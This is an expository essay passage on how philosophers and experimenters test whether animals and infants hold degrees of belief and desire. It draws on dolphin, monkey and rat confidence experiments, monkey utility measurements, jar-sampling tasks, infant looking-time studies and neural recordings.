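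Attributing beliefs and desires to a thermostat, Dennett's famous example, doesn't help us predict what it does. We can say that it wants the room to be at 20°C and believes that the room is colder, but we could predict everything it does by saying that a switch closes below 20°C. The same device would work in a fish tank, so it's hard to see what would make its belief about a room. It also has nothing that looks like a strength of belief. A better thermostat might heat more when the room is colder, but its response would reflect how cold the room is, not how likely it is to be cold. If it had two unreliable sensors and learned from their errors how much weight to give each, we would have some reason to attribute credences to it.

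Gain in prediction can't be the only test, because it depends on how much the observer knows. Davidson imagines someone who has no better way to predict what a heat-seeking missile will do than to suppose it wants to destroy an aeroplane. This observer might be justified in attributing the desire, but would be wrong, because a missile isn't capable of the rich range of behaviour we expect from a thinker.

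Starzak and Newen look for that range in how a creature uses one belief for many purposes. The smell of a particular acid triggers some ants to carry dead nestmates out of the nest, so if we know that an ant has detected the smell, we know roughly what it will do next. But what a belief leads to also depends on what the believer wants, as we saw with the umbrella.

A harder case is the piping plover, a small shorebird that pretends to have a broken wing to lead predators away from its nest. Plovers respond to new evidence, since they can learn that a particular person who has come near the nest before is harmless. But once a plover has classified something on foot near its nest as a predator, it always responds with the same display. Starzak and Newen conclude that the plover's state combines information and instruction, and isn't a belief separate from any desire. So learning is not enough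 for a separate belief if it changes only what triggers a fixed response.

We learn more from how an animal handles indirect evidence. "Thoughtful Brutes" (Bennett 1988) discusses experiments in which cockerels that saw an apparent predator gave alarm calls most often if there was a hen in the next cage, less often if there was another cockerel, and almost never if the cage was empty. The call is therefore not a simple reflex to a predator, but it might be a reflex to seeing a predator and a hen together. Bennett wanted to know whether a cockerel could learn to treat something else as a sign that a hen was there, and whether its calls would change accordingly. He guessed they would not change much.

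The test with several goals fits the account of belief best, because in it we ask what the same belief would do alongside different desires, as Elliott did with the monks. We can also apply it to degrees of belief. If a bird's fear of the pond comes from a credence of 0.2 that a hawk is near, then 0.2 should explain both how much food it takes to bring the bird there and how thirsty it has to be before it drinks there. If we need 0.2 for food and 0.6 for water, the bird probably has two separate habits instead of one credence. If it does have one credence, a sighting of the hawk should change both kinds of behaviour.

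Starzak and Newen think states can be more or less like beliefs, since an animal may be able to use the same information for two purposes, ten, or almost any. If so, we shouldn't expect a sharp line between animals with beliefs and those without. But how much a state is like a belief is separate from how strong the belief is. A plover's state may be only slightly like a belief, and the plover may still act as though a fox were certainly coming.

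## What have experiments on animals and infants measured?

Since animals can't say how sure they are, experimenters can let them avoid a hard test and record when they do. In 1995 J. D. Smith and colleagues trained a dolphin to press one paddle when it heard a tone of exactly 2,100 hertz and another when it heard a lower tone. The dolphin made more mistakes as the lower tones got closer to 2,100. The experimenters then added a third paddle that replaced the test with an easy one, and the dolphin used it mainly for tones near 2,100.

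The dolphin may have avoided these tests because it was unsure about the tone, but Hampton, in *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans* (2009), offers three other explanations. The dolphin may have learned that tones near 2,100 hertz rarely earn a reward. It may have learned that it rarely gets a reward after hesitating, since animals often waver on hard tests. Or hard tones may have given it little urge to press either of the first two paddles, so it pressed the third. None of these explanations requires the dolphin to have an opinion about the tone. To test whether it had only learned which tones to avoid, we could switch to new tones, such as 3,100 hertz against anything slightly lower, and see whether it used the third paddle sensibly straight away.

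Hampton's own experiment on rhesus monkeys, published in 2001, excludes most of these explanations. A monkey saw a picture and, after a delay, chose whether to take or skip a test that required finding the same picture among others. It got a favourite reward for passing and a less attractive one for skipping. On other trials it had to take the test. The monkeys did better on tests they chose to take than on tests they had to take, so they seem to have skipped the test when their memory was poor.

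The monkeys saw new pictures every day, so they couldn't have learned which pictures to avoid. They also chose whether to take the test before it began, so they couldn't have relied on their hesitation during it. On some trials Hampton showed them no picture to remember, and they nearly always skipped the test. According to *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* (2024), later experiments on rhesus monkeys had similar results.

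This suggests that something inside the monkeys, and not just the difficulty of the task, affected what they did. But it doesn't show that they had degrees of confidence. They may have skipped more tests after longer delays only because they had completely forgotten the picture more often.

### A smaller reward for certain

Kiani and Shadlen (2009), in *Representation of Confidence Associated with a Decision by Neurons*, had two monkeys watch a cloud of moving dots for between 0.1 and 0.9 seconds. Some of the dots moved in the same direction and the rest moved randomly. Each monkey reported the direction by looking at one of two targets, and got a drink if it was right. On half the trials, a third target appeared at least half a second after the dots disappeared. If the monkey looked at this target, it always got a drink, about 80% as large.

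Over about 150,000 trials, the monkeys chose the certain drink more often when fewer dots moved together or when they saw the dots for less time. They might have learned, like the dolphin, that some displays rarely led to a reward. But they were also more accurate when they turned down the certain drink than when they didn't have that option, even with equally difficult displays.

Suppose a monkey would be right on 70 of 100 equally difficult displays. If it takes the certain drink on 40 of them just because they are difficult, it should be right on about 70% of the other 60. If it instead takes the certain drink when its own evidence is weak, it might avoid 40 trials on which it would have been right only 22 times, and so be right on 48 of the remaining 60, or 80%. Kiani and Shadlen found this higher accuracy even when they repeated exactly the same moving dots, so the monkeys weren't just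 noticing small differences between the displays.

Lak, Costa and colleagues (2014) point out in *Orbitofrontal Cortex Is Required for Optimal Waiting Based on Decision Confidence* that an animal might instead choose the certain reward whenever it is tired or inattentive. It would then be more accurate on the trials it accepts, even though it hadn't assessed any particular judgement. Experimenters can't easily rule this out because on each trial they see either a judgement or a refusal to judge, but not both.

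Even if the monkeys did go by their confidence, we need to know their utilities to say how confident they were. If a drink's utility is proportional to its size, a monkey should take the certain drink when its credence in the direction is below 0.8. If the utility is the square root of the size, the monkey should take the certain drink when its credence is below √0.8, or about 0.89. Kiani and Shadlen adjusted the size of the certain drink so that the monkeys would choose it on nearly half of the trials that offered it. This made the brain recordings more informative, but it doesn't tell us which threshold is correct.

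### Waiting for water

In 2008 Adam Kepecs and colleagues let rats abandon a trial and start another after judging a mixture of smells (Medical Xpress, 2008). Lak, Kepecs and colleagues later used a finer measure, how long a rat was willing to wait.

Ten rats smelled mixtures of two odours and went left or right depending on which was stronger. If a rat chose correctly, water arrived after a random delay of between half a second and eight seconds. If it chose wrongly, nothing happened, so it had to decide when to give up. On 10–15% of trials, the experimenters withheld the water after a correct choice to see how long the rat would wait. This gave them a judgement and a measure of confidence on the same trial.

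A waiting rat is in much the same position as the bird searching a hedge, because each second without water is evidence that it went to the wrong side. Suppose it starts with credence C that it chose correctly. The experimenters made short delays more common than long ones in such a way that, roughly, the chance of water arriving in the next moment stays constant if the rat was right. After t seconds without water, its credence should be

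C · e^(−t/τ) / (1 − C + C · e^(−t/τ)),

where τ is 1.5 seconds. It should leave when it expects to get water faster by starting new trials. If new trials earn k drinks per second on average, the best time to wait is

τ · ln[C/(1 − C) × (1 − kτ)/(kτ)].

Here are some results for a rat that could earn a drink every 15 seconds or every 30 seconds by starting again:

| Credence at the start | Best wait if new trials earn a drink every 15 s | Best wait if they earn one every 30 s |
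|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.3 s | 4.4 s |
| 0.6 | 3.9 s | 5.0 s |
| 0.8 | 5.4 s | 6.5 s |
| 0.9 | 6.6 s | 7.7 s |

So if a rat waits 5.4 seconds, its credence might be 0.8 or, if new trials are less rewarding, about 0.65. But a rise in credence from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 1.2 seconds in both columns. We can therefore use the difference between two waits to work out how the rat's odds on the two trials compare, without knowing how much leaving is worth, provided it is worth the same both times and the rat has learned how long the water usually takes.

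The rats' waits fitted this model closely. Their choices were little better than chance when they waited only briefly, and almost always right when they waited longest. After correct choices, they waited longer if the mixture had been easy than if it had been hard, but after wrong choices they waited longer if it had been hard.

This is what we should expect if the rats go by their own noisy impression of the smell. A rat will mistake a mixture with 80% of one odour for one with less than 50% only if its impression is very inaccurate, and even then the impression will usually be only just below 50%, so the rat won't be confident. With a mixture close to 50%, its impression can easily be well on the wrong side, making it confident in the wrong choice. A rat that had only learned how long to wait after each mixture would wait equally long whether it had chosen correctly or not. General tiredness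 wouldn't explain the pattern either.

### What is the rat confident of?

These results are good evidence that rats have graded states that reflect how strong their evidence is. But it's less clear what the states are about. A rat might be confident that the mixture contained more of one odour, that water will arrive at this side, or that it made the right choice. In this task the three are normally true or false together, so the rat's waiting time doesn't show which of them it is confident about.

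Psychologists usually discuss these experiments as tests of metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking. Kiani and Shadlen think their results don't require it. On their account, neurons in the monkey's brain accumulate evidence about which way the dots are moving. The monkey could learn how often choosing a direction earns a drink when these neurons reach a given level of activity after a given time, and take the guaranteed drink instead when its chances are low.

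This explanation also appeals to learned reward, but it's very different from the one for the dolphin. If an animal has learned to avoid a particular tone, we don't need to suppose that it is more or less sure of anything about the tone. But if it has learned how much to risk given its evidence, it may well have a credence about which way the dots moved. The mushroom finder presumably also learned from experience how far to trust her impressions of mushrooms.

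We can distinguish a credence from a habit by testing whether the state still guides choices sensibly when the rewards change. Suppose a monkey has credence 0.85 in the direction and the utility of a drink is proportional to its size. The monkey should refuse a guaranteed drink that is 80% as large as the prize but accept one that is 90% as large. If it adjusted its choices as soon as it knew the new size, that would be good evidence of a credence it could combine with different desires. If it had to learn again from many trials, it might have only a habit of looking at the third target when the evidence felt weak.

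Some experiments have looked for other uses of confidence. Hampton describes monkeys that bet tokens on answers they had just given, and kept betting sensibly when the task changed from judging what they saw to remembering it. They couldn't have learned how to bet from particular pictures, but they may have relied on how long they had taken to answer. In another experiment, monkeys that hadn't seen where food was hidden tended to look down the tubes before choosing one. We would expect this if they were unsure where the food was, but also if monkeys that know where it is may reach for it before they have time to do anything else.

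### How much a monkey wants juice

Stauffer, Lak and Schultz (2014), in *Dopamine Reward Prediction Error Responses Reflect Marginal Utility*, measured two monkeys' utilities for different amounts of reward by offering them gambles. This method requires some reason to think that the monkeys understand the gambles. *A dopamine mechanism for reward maximization* (2024) describes a simple check, in which monkeys choose between two gambles that each have two equally likely prizes and differ only in the size of one prize. Monkeys choose the gamble with the larger prize. Experimenters can then look for a guaranteed amount that a monkey likes as much as a gamble, as in Ramsey's method.

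Stauffer and colleagues found that the monkeys sought risks with small amounts and avoided them with larger amounts. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a monkey is indifferent in both of these cases:

| Even chance of | Average | Certain amount it likes equally |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 ml or 0.6 ml | 0.4 ml | 0.45 ml |
| 0.8 ml or 1.2 ml | 1.0 ml | 0.9 ml |

If the monkey has credence 0.5 in each prize, its utility can't be proportional to the amount. If its utility is proportional to the amount, it must misjudge the chances. Its first answer would then imply a credence of 0.625 in the larger prize, because 0.625 × 0.6 + 0.375 × 0.2 = 0.45, and its second a credence of only 0.25. The same mistake about the chances can't explain both answers, so at least some of the pattern must come from the monkey's utilities, unless its opinion of the chances changes with the size of the prizes.

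The exact utilities still depend on assuming that the monkey treats an even chance as even. Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the same shortcut by using known probabilities, but a monkey has to learn them. The measured utilities correctly predicted how the monkeys would value new gambles, which they wouldn't have done if the monkeys had only learned a separate response to each old one. But this doesn't show that the monkeys maximise expected utility in general. Someone who distorts probabilities can also pass the simple check with the larger prize. A harder test would be to reduce all the chances by the same factor, as Kahneman and Tversky did with people, and see whether the monkeys' preferences changed.

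Stauffer and colleagues also recorded from dopamine neurons, which respond to the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected. The responses followed the utilities estimated from the monkeys' choices instead of the amount of liquid. But we can't infer how much an animal wants something from a dopamine response alone, because the response also depends on what the animal expected. In a simple model, a reward worth 1 when the animal expected 0.5 produces the same response as a reward worth 0.75 when it expected 0.25.

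### Guessing what comes out of a jar

Most of these animals had a great deal of training, but other experiments test what an animal or an infant expects the first time it sees a situation. *Probabilistic inference and Bayesian‐like estimation in animals* (2024) describes a common version in which an animal sees two collections, each a mixture of food it likes and food it likes less. An experimenter takes an item from each collection without letting the animal see what it is, and the animal chooses between the two items.

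Suppose the foods are grapes and carrots, in two jars. The animal should choose the item from the jar with the higher *proportion* of grapes, but it might do well by following a simpler rule. It could choose the jar with more grapes, or the one with fewer carrots. No single pair of jars can show that it follows neither rule, because a jar with fewer grapes and more carrots than another also has a lower proportion of grapes. We need at least two pairs:

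| Better jar | Worse jar | Rule "more grapes" chooses | Rule "fewer carrots" chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 grapes, 4 carrots (75% grapes) | 60 grapes, 40 carrots (60%) | worse jar | better jar |
| 60 grapes, 20 carrots (75%) | 5 grapes, 5 carrots (50%) | better jar | worse jar |

Earlier experiments suggested that apes, capuchin monkeys and human infants can use proportions in this way. Placì, Eckert and colleagues tested 11 macaques in four experiments and found that they used simple rules instead (*Long-tailed macaques (Macaca fascicularis) can use simple heuristics*, 2018). The difference may lie in how animals get their evidence. *Long-tailed macaques extract statistical information from repeated types of events* (2019) found that the same species can learn from how often things happen. So an animal might have sensible expectations about an event it has seen many times but not about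 a new jar.

An animal also needs to do more than tell proportions apart. *Are Tonkean macaques able to make intuitive statistical inferences?* (2026) describes two rhesus macaques that learned to choose the picture with a higher ratio of rewarded to unrewarded symbols, and then did the same with new ratios. This shows that they could compare ratios, but doing so doesn't require any expectation about an item drawn from a collection.

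If an ape passes the test with jars, it's fairly clear what its belief is about. It has no history of rewards from these particular hands, so it seems to expect that one of them is more likely to hold a grape. But we can't infer from its choice how much more likely it thinks that is. To measure this, we could also offer it a piece of apple it is sure to get. If it likes the apple exactly halfway between a grape and a carrot, it should choose a hand over the apple only if its credence that the hand holds a grape is above ½.

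Experimenters usually measure how long infants look at an event. If a box contains mostly red balls, infants tend to look longer when someone takes out an improbable sample, such as several yellow ones. *Infants’ Looking to Surprising Events* (2016) also mentions experiments in which infants crawl or search for what they want, with similar results. An infant might look longer at a yellow sample just because it contrasts with the balls in the box, but if the same expectation also affects where the infant goes, it's more like a credence.

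A different control changes what the infant knows about the person taking the balls. *Calculated Feelings* (2023) describes experiments in which 11-month-olds first learned that someone wanted white balls. They then expected her to take white balls from a box of mostly red ones if she could see into it, and mostly red balls if she couldn't. The box held the same balls in both cases, so a simple contrast between the box and the sample doesn't explain the difference. The infants seem to have combined evidence about the box with evidence about the person.

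Still, it's not certain that infants calculate with proportions. *Infants' Looking to Surprising Events* mentions a study in which 12-month-olds failed when only one object came out. Placì, Fischer and Rakoczy (2020), in *Do infants and preschoolers quantify probabilities based on proportions?*, note that earlier experiments had found that 12-month-olds used proportions but three- and four-year-olds did not. It would be odd for children to lose this ability and regain it later, so at least some of the tasks may have measured something else. Looking time also has no obvious scale. An infant who looks twice as long at one result as at another doesn't necessarily think the first result was half as likely.

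### Looking for credence in the brain

Brain recordings could help where behaviour doesn't settle how strong a belief is. While their monkeys watched the dots, Kiani and Shadlen recorded from 70 neurons in the parietal cortex, an area towards the back of the brain. Each neuron fired quickly when the monkey was going to choose one target and slowly when it was going to choose the opposite one. When the monkey later took the certain drink, the neurons had usually been firing at a rate in between, even before the monkey knew it was available.

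The firing rates on these trials varied much less than they would have if the in-between average came from an all-or-nothing state, with the neurons firing quickly on some trials and slowly on others. So the recordings support degrees of confidence in a way that skipping a test does not. Random changes in firing also helped to predict whether the monkey would take the certain drink, even when the dots were identical.

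This still doesn't show that the neurons' activity *is* the monkey's credence. A neural signal might vary with confidence without affecting what the animal does, as a speedometer varies with a car's speed without moving the car. Zylberberg and Shadlen's follow-up, *A population representation of the confidence in a decision* (2025), found that shortly before a monkey reports its choice, similar neurons carry information about whether the choice is correct. It also showed that this information could produce the patterns of confidence we see in humans. But the monkey may not use this information, even though a scientist can.

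Lak and colleagues used a drug to switch off part of the orbitofrontal cortex, an area at the front of the brain, in four rats. The rats judged smells as accurately as before and waited just as long on average. But their waiting times matched their accuracy less closely, because they waited longer after mistakes and less long after correct choices. Switching off places outside this area in three other rats had no such effect. So the rats needed this area to act on their confidence, but as Lak and colleagues admit, it may receive information about confidence from elsewhere.

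Even a signal that affects behaviour might represent how much reward an animal expects, which depends on both credence and utility. In the dots task, a correct answer always earned the same drink, so the more confident a monkey was, the more reward it should have expected from its choice. Kiani and Shadlen argue that expected reward doesn't fully explain the neurons' activity, but they accept that the subjective value of a choice is equivalent to certainty in this task. To separate credence from expected reward, we could make the drink for one direction twice as large. A signal for credence in that direction should stay the same, while a signal for expected reward should double if utility is proportional to the size of the drink.

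Some evidence suggests that the brain separates these quantities. *Frontal cortex neuron types categorically encode single decision variables* (2019) reports distinct groups of neurons, including some whose activity matches confidence and others that carry a combined value. Masset, Ott and colleagues found single neurons in rats whose activity tracks confidence whether the rat has judged a smell or a sound, and also predicts more than one kind of behaviour. This looks more like a credence than a link between one stimulus and one response. But if the same neurons respond to confidence about both smells and sounds, their activity alone can't show which the rat is confident about. Its belief that one smell was stronger may depend on these neurons together with others.

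We also need to know which credence a firing rate corresponds to. Suppose we find a signal that changes with the evidence but stays the same when only the rewards change. We could record it while a rat waits in a task where we know how much leaving is worth, and might find that a certain rate goes with a credence of 0.8. If we later saw the same rate in a task where we didn't know how much leaving was worth, we would have a reason to interpret a wait of 5.4 seconds as a credence of 0.8 rather than 0.65. But we would still have got the 0.8 from the rat's behaviour in the first task, and we would have to assume that the signal plays the same role in the second.
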